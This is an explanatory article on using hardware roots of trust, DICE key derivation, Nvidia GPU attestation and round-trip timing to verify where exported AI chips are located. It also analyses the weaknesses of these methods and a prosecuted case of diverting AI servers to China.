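# Hardware roots of trust and signed attestation on AI chips as a basis for trusted location claims

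## What a trusted location claim says and what it depends on

A trusted location claim for an AI chip consists of a signed answer from the chip and a measured response time. Together, they allow a distant party to conclude that a particular chip was near a known place at a known time. Suppose a chip's owner says it is in a data centre in Singapore. A landmark (a server at a known place, in this case in the same city) sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip puts the number in a short message, signs the message with its secret key and sends it back. The reply arrives after two milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a two-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 200 kilometres away, which rules out Kuala Lumpur, some 300 kilometres from Singapore. A four-millisecond response would have allowed a distance of 400 kilometres,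 so the chip could have been in either city.

Most of the interest in such claims comes from export controls. The United States restricts the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, but a chip sold lawfully to a third country can be shipped on from there. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) counted this among the field's unsolved problems, because nobody could know where an exported chip was or who owned it. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, calls the arrangement "kind of an honor-based system" in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. Inspectors can visit data centres, but visits are expensive and inspectors can be fooled. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the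 server maker Super Micro, who allegedly set up non-working replicas of servers, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines already on their way to China. A fresh signature from a secret key is much harder to fake than a sticker, and checking it requires no visit. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

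Cloud customers have a related worry, because a contract or data-protection law may require their data to stay in one country. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) points out that the tenant of a rented chip cannot inspect the machine and must rely on the provider's statement of its region. Governments might one day need evidence of where each other's chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats locating AI chips as a step that often has to come before checking what they are doing. For now, the pressure to verify location is American and commercial. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia will require specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence tool. Eastland reports in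 *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill.

A satellite receiver would give a far more exact position, to within a few metres in good conditions, but proposals for AI chips rarely rely on one. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains that this is because reception inside a data centre is poor and researchers have built, for about $200, equipment that feeds a receiver false GPS signals. An adversary who can forge a radio signal still cannot make a signal arrive before it could have covered the distance.

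### The cryptographic terms

A *hash* is a short string of fixed length that a standard function computes from any data, whether a one-line message or a chip's entire firmware (the low-level software that starts and manages the chip). Changing the data even slightly produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

A *key pair* is two mathematically linked numbers, one private and one public. The holder of the private key can use it to compute a *signature* on a message (in practice, on the message's hash). Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, but the public key doesn't help them produce one. A *certificate* is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular device. The key that signed the certificate has its own certificate, and this chain leads up to a root certificate that the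 chip's maker publishes. A *nonce* is a random number that the sender uses only once, like the one in the Singapore example.

A chip's device key is the private key that identifies it, and attestation is the chip's signing of statements about itself. A chip ordinarily can't attest to its location. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for locating chips by mobile-network signals, notes that attestation on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips covers the state of the firmware and whether the chip's protected mode is on, but not where the chip is. The location has to be inferred from timing measured by a clock at the other end of the connection.

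### The claim as an argument

Written out in full, the inference from the exchange to the location needs six premises.

1. The device key signed the answer.
2. That key exists in one chip only.
3. The chip is running the firmware that the verifier (the party checking the answer) expects.
4. The chip produced the answer after the landmark sent the challenge.
5. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be.
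6. The landmark is honest and stands where the records place it.

If all six are true, it follows only that this chip was within a certain radius of the landmark at some moment after the challenge was sent and before the answer arrived.

The first two premises establish the chip's identity and are easy to confuse. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes a fraud in which someone moves the real chip and leaves a decoy behind to answer the challenges. A decoy without the key fails because its signature does not match the public key in the chip's certificate, but a decoy with a copy of the key passes because its signatures are as good as the original's. The verifier can therefore check by calculation in every exchange that the right key produced the signature (premise 1), but whether only the real chip holds that key (premise 2) depends on how the maker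 created it and how well the chip has protected it since. IAPS lists the secrecy of the key as an assumption of the whole method, and Scher and Thiergart call possible extraction of the key the method's main security issue.

In a relay, by contrast, somebody in Singapore could receive the challenge, forward it to the genuine chip in another country and pass back a valid signature. But the detour adds to the response time that the landmark measures. Alpay and Alpay warn of another version, in which a machine in the approved place answers on behalf of a chip somewhere else. That works only if the machine can pass for the chip, and whether it can depends on premise 2.

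Altered firmware can undermine a location claim indirectly, even though the chip must still receive the nonce before signing it. The firmware might expose the key or sign false statements about the chip's own state. It might also answer faster than the verifier expects. If the verifier subtracts an allowance for signing time, a chip that signs faster can be farther away than the verifier calculates. At fibre speed, each millisecond gained allows about 100 kilometres of extra distance. Tee and Happel raise this problem with their own method, in which the chip computes a hardware fingerprint instead of a signature. An adversary who speeds up that computation could use the time saved to move the chip farther away. The verifier's evidence for premise 3 is a set of firmware hashes, called measurements, that the chip reports under its own signature. This evidence depends on some part of the chip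 that the owner cannot alter and that takes the measurements correctly.

Premise 4 depends on the nonce. If the landmark sent the same nonce twice, an owner could record the first answer, ship the chip abroad and replay the recording. If the owner could guess future nonces, the chip could sign answers to them before it left. So the nonces have to be unpredictable and come from a set too large for anyone to work through in advance.

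A host can add delay but cannot remove the delay that distance imposes, so Alpay and Alpay call round-trip time one-sided evidence. A quick answer shows that the chip is near, but a slow one may mean that the chip is far away, that the network is congested, or that the owner is holding the answer back. The exchange can therefore support the claim that a chip is close to Singapore, or that it is outside a restricted country if the whole circle lies outside that country. Showing that a chip is inside the restricted country would require a quick answer to a landmark well within it, which an owner with something to hide can delay.

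The sixth premise gets less attention than it deserves. When Alpay and Alpay timed a rented chip from 169 public measurement probes, one probe reported a reply in under a millisecond, though its registered position was too far away for any signal to make the trip in that time. They attributed this to a wrong entry in the register and discarded the result because it disagreed with the other 168. With a single landmark, they would have had nothing to compare it with. Malice is harder to deal with than error, because whoever controls a landmark can report false times. IAPS cites work by Jiang and colleagues in which an adversary who manipulated a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated position by about 700 kilometres. It also observes that the landmarks most useful for monitoring a restricted country are the ones nearest that country's security services.

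How well the premises must withstand attack depends on who might attack them. A domestic company watched by a regulator has little to gain from attacking a chip and much to lose. A smuggler's shell company will spend money on an attack if nobody will notice, and a hostile state may not mind being noticed. Scher and Thiergart, who have treaties in mind, assume opponents who physically possess the chips and may have billions of dollars to spend on defeating the checks. The same exchange could satisfy a cloud customer but give governments little assurance about each other.

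### What a sound claim leaves open

Avellar and Grunewald separate three questions about an exported chip: where it is, who is using it and what they are using it for. The timing exchange addresses only the first. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that some Chinese companies rent computing power from overseas data centres equipped with Nvidia chips. It also reports that the US Commerce Department said on 17 November it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, countries that Chinese firms have used in this way. Every chip in such a data centre could pass every location check. The location claim also shows only where the signing chip is, so a cloud customer still needs evidence that this chip is the one processing the data.

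A claim also applies only to the moment of the check. Between checks, the chip could have been anywhere that left it time to get back, so hourly checks rule out much more than monthly ones. There are no checks before the chip is installed and connected to a network. Avellar and Grunewald stress that the method therefore gives almost no information during shipping and warehousing, when a dealer can divert a crate without causing a failed check.

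If a chip does not respond, the verifier cannot tell whether it is in a warehouse, broken, disconnected by an owner who dislikes the scheme, or running in a country where it should not be. A missing response is a useful signal only if somebody keeps a list of the chips that should be responding, which is one reason IAPS wants location checks combined with a central registry of chips and their buyers.

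### Locating a chip and disabling it

Writers use the terms inconsistently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI through hardware, puts the timing method under "chip location tracking", although tracking usually suggests a continuous record kept by someone other than the owner. IAPS describes a milder arrangement in which the owner claims an approximate position for a chip and others can verify the claim, but outsiders gain no way to monitor the chip on their own initiative. The distinction depends partly on policy, because a regulator who demanded a claim every hour and stored them all would come close to tracking the chip.

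The distinction between locating a chip and restricting it is clearer. Geofencing means that the chip limits or stops its own work outside an approved area. Remote shut-off means that an outside party can disable the chip wherever it is. A location claim does neither. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues for location checks on the ground that a chip that had been moved would keep working exactly as before. Nvidia rejects shut-off in principle, writing in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Burga argues in Semiconductor Engineering that verification gives an attacker hardly anything new to target, whereas a mechanism that can turn chips off is itself worth capturing.

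Geofencing also changes who has to trust whom. In the Singapore exchange, the landmark's operator determines the chip's location, and the chip does not need that information. A geofenced chip has to work out its own position and act on the result, so it becomes the party that someone can deceive. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus gives the example of a chip in a private data centre that measures its distance to Google's servers. The owner can set up impostor servers at the same network addresses, and the chip will calculate that it is five milliseconds from Google. To prevent this, the landmark and the chip must each prove their identity to the other.

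The two functions can be combined. IAPS mentions "region locking", in which a chip whose location nobody can verify stops working or loses some of its communication speed until the owner explains, and *5G CATS* builds the enforcement step into dedicated hardware. A regulator could also restrict chips without knowing their location. Scher and Thiergart, for example, discuss chips that need an operating licence from an international regulator.

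## Hardware roots of trust and the identity of a single chip

A verifier cannot directly inspect the firmware of a chip in a distant data centre, so it has to rely on what the chip reports. It cannot trust that report if the chip's owner can alter the part that produces it. Attestation therefore starts from a root of trust, which is hardware and unchangeable code that the verifier trusts without further proof. Premises 1 to 3 of the location argument all depend on it: that the device key signed the answer, that only one chip holds the key, and that the chip is running the expected firmware.

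The Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024), a guide from the industry body behind many of the field's standards, assigns the root of trust three functions. It must measure the first piece of changeable firmware before that firmware runs. It must store the measurements where later software cannot overwrite them, and the chip's secrets where later software cannot read them. It must also report the measurements by signing them with a protected key. If measurement fails, altered firmware is recorded as unaltered. If the storage leaks, somebody can copy the key and use a decoy in Singapore to impersonate a chip in another country. If the reporting function signs anything the firmware sends it, the firmware can obtain a genuine signature on false measurements.

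The guide treats measurement as a special case because nothing runs earlier that could check it. Ideally, the measuring part would be a few lines of code that compute one hash and stop. On a real processor, the memory controller and many other components have to work before the chip can compute a hash, and a fault in any of them could corrupt the first measurement. The verifier is therefore trusting more components than the term "root of trust" suggests, and most of them also serve other purposes.

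### Secure boot and measured boot

In secure boot, each stage of the start-up checks the maker's signature on the next stage's firmware and runs it only if the signature is valid. In measured boot, each stage records a hash of the next stage's firmware, then runs that firmware whatever it contains.

Suppose an owner writes firmware that answers challenges faster than the verifier expects. Secure boot prevents the chip from starting it. Measured boot alone lets it start, but records a hash that the verifier does not recognise. If the owner instead loads an old version of the maker's own firmware with a known security flaw, secure boot accepts it because the signature is genuine, unless the chip also has a rule against old versions. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that Nvidia's GPUs need attestation as well as secure boot because a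 valid signature does not show that firmware is free of flaws or that Nvidia still approves of it. A measurement identifies the version, so the verifier can reject it.

Measured boot only works if altered firmware cannot erase the entry that exposes it. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security processor found in most business computers, handles this with registers that software can add to but never set directly. When a stage adds a measurement, the TPM computes

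new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Later firmware can go on adding measurements, but it has no practical way of choosing additions that bring the register back to the value an honest start-up would have produced. The order counts too, since adding A and then B gives a different value from adding B and then A. The machine keeps an ordinary log beside the register, and the verifier recomputes the chain of hashes from the log to see whether it arrives at the same value.

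Neither method monitors the firmware once it is running. If an attacker exploits a flaw an hour after start-up, the measurements will still match the approved version.

### On the die or on the board

A root of trust can be part of the processor itself ("on the die") or a separate security chip on the circuit board. TPMs come in both forms. A virtual TPM is software for virtual machines that has no hardware root of its own and depends on the host.

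The Trusted Computing Group describes a trade-off between putting the TPM on a separate chip and building it into the processor. A separate chip communicates with the processor over wires on the board, which someone with access to the board may be able to tap. Building the TPM into the processor reduces that risk. But a dedicated security chip can be manufactured in ways that make it harder to probe, and those methods may not be available for a processor built for speed.

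For a location claim there is a further difference, and I think a larger one, in what the key identifies.

A key on the processor's die stays with the processor, whereas a key in a separate chip identifies only that chip, which a technician with the right tools can remove from the board. If the verifier relied on the separate chip's signature, an owner could ship the GPU abroad and leave the chip in Singapore to sign attestations for the GPU.

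The industry's partial remedy is a platform certificate, a signed description of a machine as it left the maker. It can list components such as plug-in cards, and each firm that makes an authorised change before delivery can add a signed amendment. Comparing the list with the machine shows whether the parts still match, provided that each part can authenticate itself.

A modern server contains many roots of trust. The disk controllers, management controller and graphics processors may each have one, often from different suppliers. A signed answer from "the server" therefore comes from one component, and the verifier has to know which one.

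### From the factory to the running chip

A chip's identity begins with a random number, typically 256 bits long. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible numbers of that length, so guessing the right one is practically impossible. The factory can store the number permanently by burning it into fuses, which are tiny links whose state can be changed only once.

Premise 2 depends partly on whether the chip or factory equipment generates the secret number, and the finished chips look the same either way. If the chip generates it, the factory never needs to see it. If factory equipment generates it and writes it into the chip, a copy exists outside the chip for at least a moment, and the verifier has to trust that the factory deleted it.

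The maker next issues a certificate for the matching public key. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) describes this endorsement, before the device ships, as one of the three things on which attestation depends, along with the device's ability to sign and the verifier's checks. The maker rarely signs device certificates with its root key. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* describes a typical arrangement for the TPM in one of its switches:

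1. Nvidia's root authority certifies itself.
2. The root authority certifies an intermediate authority for TPM identities, at Nvidia's headquarters.
3. The intermediate authority certifies the authorities at the manufacturing facilities.
4. A facility's authority certifies the signing key of each device.

A factory can thus certify thousands of devices without having the root key, but this means more people and machines can certify a device. Anyone who obtained a factory's signing key could certify a key that had never been inside a chip, and a verifier who checked only the certificate chain would accept it.

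When the chip powers on, it first runs the boot ROM. Because this code is part of the silicon, the owner cannot change it, and the maker cannot repair a flaw in it after the chip leaves the factory. The boot ROM checks or measures the first mutable firmware, the earliest code that an update can replace. That firmware does the same for the next stage, and so on until the chip is ready for work.

The secret and the factory's certificate persist through every update and change of owner. Neither is tied to a buyer or a place, so after a resale the same key works for the new owner. Linking a key to a buyer requires a separate record, such as the chip registry that IAPS proposes.

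### How DICE ties the key to the firmware

A TPM keeps its signing key apart from its measurements, so the key stays the same when the firmware changes. DICE (the Device Identifier Composition Engine) combines the two. It needs very little extra hardware, which suits it to components inside a larger machine. The chip derives a new secret at each stage of the start-up:

derived secret 1 = H(device secret ‖ H(first firmware))

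derived secret 2 = H(derived secret 1 ‖ H(second firmware))

A fixed calculation then turns each derived secret into a key pair. As soon as the chip has computed derived secret 1, a hardware latch makes the device secret unreadable until the next restart. All code that runs after the boot ROM can be replaced, so it should never be able to read the device secret, on which the chip's identity depends.

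A small example illustrates the effect, using simple arithmetic in place of the hash function. Suppose the device secret is 57 and the first firmware consists of three bytes, 12, 7 and 30. The firmware's measurement is the sum of the bytes multiplied by 1, 2 and 3 respectively, reduced to its remainder after division by 97. The sum is 116, so the measurement is 19. Each derived secret comes from adding the measurement to the previous secret, cubing the result and taking the remainder after division by 101. Adding 19 to 57 gives 76, so derived secret 1 is 30. If the second firmware has a measurement of 40, the same calculation gives 4 for derived secret 2.

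Now change the middle byte of the first firmware from 7 to 8, or run the original firmware on a chip whose device secret is 58:

| Case | Device secret | Measurement of first firmware | Derived secret 1 | Derived secret 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chip and firmware | 57 | 19 | 30 | 4 |
| One byte altered | 57 | 21 | 54 | 61 |
| Another chip, original firmware | 58 | 19 | 13 | 3 |

The altered byte changes derived secret 2 even though the second firmware is unchanged. A real hash function scatters the results far more widely than this arithmetic does. SHA-256, a common one, turns the letter "a" into a string that begins ca978112 and "b" into one that begins 3e23e816. Unlike this arithmetic, it also cannot practically be run backwards.

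In DICE, each stage signs a certificate for the next stage before handing over control, and the certificate includes the hash of the next stage's code. Altered firmware gets its own key and a certificate containing its own hash. It cannot sign with the approved firmware's key because the chip never derives that key for it. DICE does not stop altered firmware from running, but the verifier can see that it ran. The verifier follows the certificates from the last one back to the factory's, and then to the maker's root.

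A routine update changes the derived keys just as tampering does, so a register of chips should list the key the maker certified at the factory. If it listed the key that signs the daily answers, every update would make the chip look like a new one.

The same property limits the damage from some leaks. If flawed firmware reveals its key, the corrected version gets a different key, which the thief cannot calculate without an earlier secret. The stolen key still works with its old certificate, but the verifier can refuse that certificate because it contains the hash of the flawed version. A leak of the device secret is much worse, because somebody who learned the number 57 in the example could calculate 30 and then 4 for the approved firmware, or the corresponding numbers for any other firmware, without the chip.

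DICE also depends on each stage erasing its received secret before the next stage starts. This is easy in a small controller, but the Trusted Computing Group concedes that it becomes difficult in larger systems. The group has therefore specified a protected component, the DICE Protection Environment, which keeps the derived secrets and uses them for the firmware.

One variant of DICE is poorly suited to location claims. To save circuitry, the device uses no key pairs and instead sends a final hash, which the verifier checks by repeating the calculation. This requires access to the device secret, so the verifier could produce the chip's answers itself, and Premise 2 fails by design. That may be acceptable inside one company, but it is unlikely to satisfy two governments.

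### What is known about Nvidia's GPUs

Outsiders reconstructed much of what is publicly known about the root of trust in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, studied the H100, a Hopper-generation GPU. They combined Nvidia's patents and presentations with experiments on its kernel driver, the only open-source part of the protected system. They said they were speculating about components they could not observe.

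Three small processors on the H100 take part in secure start-up. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU. The GSP then checks and starts the third processor, SEC2, which handles security functions such as decrypting incoming data. Some boards also carry an external root of trust, a Microchip CEC1736 security chip, which starts before the FSP.

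When the external chip is present, it and the FSP's own boot ROM both check the FSP's firmware. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, an unnamed respondent explains that the external chip controls the flash memory that holds the firmware, including updates to it, so it makes sense for that chip to check the contents too. The external chip can also attest to its own state and to the contents of the flash memory, which makes it a second signer on the board, with an identity separate from the GPU's.

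Nvidia burns a unique identity key into fuses on each H100 when it makes the silicon. The chip signs its reports with a separate attestation key, and the identity key signs that key's certificate. According to Gu and colleagues, the chip derives the attestation key from measurements of certain security fuses that Nvidia sets at manufacture. The full chain has five certificates: one for the attestation key, one for the device's identity, one for the provisioning authority, one for the model and Nvidia's root. The GPU supplies the first two, and the driver, which runs on the owner's machine, supplies the other three. The verifier therefore replaces the supplied root certificate with its own copy, since an owner who could choose the root could forge the rest of the chain.

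The sources differ on which processor signs the report. According to Nvidia's patents, SEC2 signs it, and only SEC2 can access the identity key. A company presentation says the FSP signs it, and the forum respondent says a partition of the GSP's software does. Gu and colleagues remark that the difference between the patents and the presentation does not affect the process for the user. That is fair for a customer who trusts Nvidia's design as a whole, but someone assessing how well the key is protected against theft needs to know which firmware can use it, and the public accounts do not establish this. Gu and colleagues also could not determine how Nvidia installs and updates SEC2's firmware, and their account of the fuses does not specify whether the chip or the factory's equipment generates the identity key.

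Nvidia has published more about some of the parts around the GPU. Its *Switch System Attestation View* covers the switch tray of a GB200 NVL system, a rack-scale machine in which switch chips connect the GPUs. On that tray, separate external roots of trust attest to the firmware of the management controller, a programmable logic chip, the host processor and the switch chips, and a TPM attests to the programs that load the operating system. The page also allows for internal roots of trust, but every component it lists uses an external one or the TPM. None of these attestation keys identifies a GPU, so a timed answer from the tray would locate only the tray, and the verifier would have to assume that the GPUs were still attached to it.

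Nvidia's clearest published example of a DICE chain is for a network card. Nvidia's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describes six levels of certificates. The top three come with the firmware image, and the factory writes the fourth into protected memory. The card generates the last two at every start and keeps them only until it loses power. The fifth contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first mutable firmware, and the sixth contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards.

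| | H100 GPU | ConnectX-9 network card | TPM on the GB200 switch tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates in the chain | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Certificate that identifies the device | Device identity certificate | Level 4 | Level 4 |
| Key that signs measurements | Attestation key, certified by the identity key | Level 6 key, new when the firmware changes | The level 4 key itself |
| Main source | Gu and colleagues | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |

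NVIDIA states that only the attesting components hold and can use their private keys. A certificate cannot prove this, because it would look the same if someone had copied the key.

### AMD and the open Caliptra design

AMD also uses DICE in its data-centre accelerators, so they too have a lasting identity from the factory and keys that change with the firmware. AMD's root certificate is different, so a location scheme that covered both companies' chips would need to accept two roots and keep two lists of approved firmware.

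Caliptra, a project launched by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia in 2022, aims to let outsiders see how such a root of trust works. It publishes the circuit design and firmware of a security block that chipmakers can build into larger processors. The block follows DICE, and anyone can read how it derives its keys and when it hides the device secret, so this part of the chip need not be subject to the kind of uncertainty that surrounds SEC2.

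Even with an open design, the verifier has to trust the manufacturer, because reading the design does not show that a particular chip matches it or that the factory kept no copies of the secrets it wrote into the fuses. Caliptra partly addresses the second problem by letting the owner add random bits after delivery. It mixes these bits with the factory's secret to derive another identity key, which someone who stole only the factory's records could not reproduce. This protects an honest owner against a careless or corrupt factory. In a location check, however, the owner is the party under suspicion, and an owner who had obtained the factory's secret might also know the added bits.

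### A serial number against a device key

The Super Micro case shows how far an inspector can rely on a printed identity. On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and senior vice president of the server maker; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The company is not a defendant, as it noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

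In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their end user. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. To satisfy Super Micro's own compliance team, the defendants allegedly filled the buyer's storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. Some of the replicas appeared again at a US Commerce Department inspection, which took place in December 2025 according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Before the inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the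 replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this.

Sun has since pleaded guilty to conspiracy and obstruction charges, according to an October 2026 report by the Russian trade site ServerNews, *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA*, which cites Datacenter Dynamics. His plea alone does not confirm every detail of the prosecutors' account, and an indictment does not prove the charges against the other two men.

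A serial number cannot prove a chip's identity because anyone who reads it can copy it. An inspector who compares the sticker with a list learns only that whoever prepared the machine knew the number. A chip can prove that it has its device key without revealing the key, and a replica with no working chip cannot produce a signature. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening by serial number first, then confirming the result by attestation from a powered-on chip.

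In a warehouse, that means unpacking servers, connecting them to power and querying them, because a genuine server can't be told apart from a dummy by querying it while it is boxed and unpowered. The inspector would not have to test them all. If every machine is a dummy, the first test will reveal it. If one in ten is a dummy, a random sample of 22 has about a 90% chance of including at least one. The inspector has to choose the sample, though, because the host could otherwise offer only working machines.

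A valid signature also has to come from the right chip. The certificate chain shows only that Nvidia made the chip, so a smuggler could pass a test based on the chain alone by filling a few racks with other genuine Nvidia chips. The inspector needs a record, made before the shipment left, of which device keys were in which servers. The Trusted Computing Group describes the same need among cloud customers, who want to know that the physical machine they were promised is the one running their work. The record also makes the sticker useful, because the inspector can read its number, look up the matching key and request a signature from the chip.

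The inspector must also disconnect the machine from every network during the test to rule out a relay to the genuine chip in China. A remote verifier cannot do this and has to rely on the response time to detect a relay.

Commerce might have learned little from remote checks at first, because the buyer's cover story was that the servers were in storage and so would not respond. Over time, though, the buyer would have found it hard to explain why thousands of servers, bought for a large share of $2.5 billion, had still not been switched on.

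## What an attestation report proves and what it leaves open

A chip answers a remote check with an attestation report, a signed message that contains the chip's measurements and the verifier's nonce. Someone must then know what the measurements should be, check whether the maker has revoked the chip's certificates, and decide what to do with the result. Different organisations can do these jobs, but Nvidia does most of them for its own GPUs.

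*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) names each job in attestation. The document, usually cited as RFC 9334, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It covers attestation in general, and Nvidia's GPU attestation follows it, according to Gu and colleagues.

| Role | What it does | In a location check on an Nvidia GPU |
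|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The GPU |
| Endorser | Vouches for the device's ability to measure and sign | Nvidia, through the device's certificates |
| Reference value provider | Publishes the measurements that approved firmware should produce | Nvidia, through its manifest service |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | Nvidia's attestation service, or software that somebody else runs |
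| Relying party | Acts on the result | A regulator or cloud customer |

RFC 9334 describes two routes for the evidence. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result and shows that result to anyone who asks. In the background-check model, the attester gives the evidence to the relying party, who passes it to the verifier.

The choice matters for a location check because a regulator who accepts passports may be looking at a result that the owner has stored for hours, and has no chip response that it can time. To measure distance, the landmark has to send the nonce and receive the chip's signed answer itself. It can forward the answer to a verifier at any time afterward, because it has already recorded the timing.

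### One report from start to finish

Suppose a verifier wants to check an H100 in the Singapore data centre. It generates a 32-byte random nonce and sends it to the server.

The nonce reaches the GPU through software that the owner controls. A developer traces the route in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*. Nvidia's management library passes the request to the kernel driver, which requests signed measurements from the GSP using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), the standard protocol by which a component hands over its certificates and measurements. The developer had loaded a modified driver and found that the measurements still matched Nvidia's reference values. A reply explains that the measurements Nvidia labels "driver" cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. Nvidia's attestation does not check the driver itself.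 A modified driver can't forge the GPU's signature, but it could send the nonce to a GPU somewhere else, and no measurement would reveal that.

The GPU returns the report, signed with its attestation key. According to Gu and colleagues, the H100's report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. Another block of data identifies the versions of the driver and the vBIOS, the firmware stored in flash memory on the GPU's board.

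The verifier checks that signature and follows the five certificates up to Nvidia's root. It also queries Nvidia's revocation service, because a certificate's signature still verifies after Nvidia has stopped trusting the key. The service uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to report each certificate's status as good, revoked or unknown. Someone who controls the network could record a "good" response and replay it after a revocation, so the OCSP request needs its own nonce.

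Nvidia publishes the approved measurements in signed files called reference integrity manifests, with separate manifests for the driver's firmware and the vBIOS. The verifier next reads the two version numbers from the report, downloads the matching manifests and checks their signatures and certificates. It then compares the report's measurements with the approved ones, and the GPU fails if any measurement doesn't match.

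The owner or customer can run these checks with Nvidia's local verifier or send the evidence to a cloud service, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* puts NRAS at the centre of the system. The service opened in July 2023 for the H100 and added Blackwell in January 2025, according to Nvidia's *Releases*. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, who work at Intel and Nvidia, write that NRAS accepts the report, fetches the manifests, calls the revocation service, makes the comparison and returns a signed token.

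The GPU signs the report, but Nvidia signs the token, so a relying party who sees only the token is trusting Nvidia's statement that it checked a GPU's signature.

### The claims in the token

A token consists of named claims, which NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists and defines. Intel (2026), whose own attestation service passes GPU evidence to NRAS, publishes a sample token for Blackwell GPUs. The main claims for one of them are:

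| Claim | Value in Intel's sample |
|---|---|
| Nonce, and whether the report contains it | 64 hexadecimal digits; true |
| Signature on the report verified | True |
| Status of the device's certificates | Valid, not revoked, expiring on 31 December 9999 |
| Firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report | True |
| Driver version | 590.48.01 |
| vBIOS version | 97.00.D9.00.35 |
| Manifest signatures verified | True, with certificates expiring in October and December 2027 |
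| Measurements match the manifests | Success |
| Hardware model | GB100 |
| Device identifier | A 48-digit number, different for each GPU |
| Secure boot | On |
| Debug facilities | Disabled |

A separate claim gives a single true-or-false result for all the GPUs in the request (up to eight). Intel recommends it as the main field for a pass-or-fail decision. It is enough for a customer who only wants to know that the GPUs are safe to use, but it does not identify them, so a location scheme also has to read each device identifier and look it up in a register.

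A device certificate expires in the year 9999, so in practice it never lapses. If somebody copied the key, reports signed with the copy would keep passing verification until Nvidia revoked the certificate.

Nvidia has made its attestation claims more detailed. In version 2.0, a single true-or-false claim covered the certificate chain's validity, expiry and revocation status, and whether it matched the firmware. Version 3.0, introduced in April 2025, reports these separately and adds the reason for any revocation. A regulator can therefore tell a chip with a revoked certificate from one whose certificate does not match its firmware.

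### What a valid report establishes

NVIDIA describes attestation as cryptographic proof that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic firmware. More exactly, when every check passes, the verifier knows that:

- a private key that Nvidia had certified, and had not revoked, signed the report;
- the measurements in the report match the values that Nvidia published for the firmware versions named there;
- the signing took place after the verifier generated the nonce.

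These findings support premises 1, 3 and 4 of the location argument. They do not establish premise 2, that the key exists only in that chip, because a report signed with a copied key could pass the same checks.

Nvidia's list has no claim for a chip's location. According to the privacy notice in NVIDIA's *Introduction* to NRAS, the company collects IP addresses together with each GPU's unique identity. But an IP address is only indirect evidence of a chip's location, because it belongs to whichever machine sent the request. An owner can send requests through a server in another country, and when a customer uses Intel's service, Intel forwards the evidence to Nvidia. The addresses might give an investigator a lead, but they can't replace a timed response.

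The list also has no claim for the owner or for the work the GPU is doing. A GPU training a large model can produce the same firmware measurements as an idle one. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) shows how much has to be added to obtain evidence about the work. The system runs the whole task inside a protected virtual machine on an Intel processor. It hashes the data, the operation and the output, and combines these hashes with the H100's attestation in a report that the processor signs. This slowed common operations by less than 11%. But the machine's operator has to run the task inside the system, so the report can show that a declared task took place but not that the GPU did nothing else.

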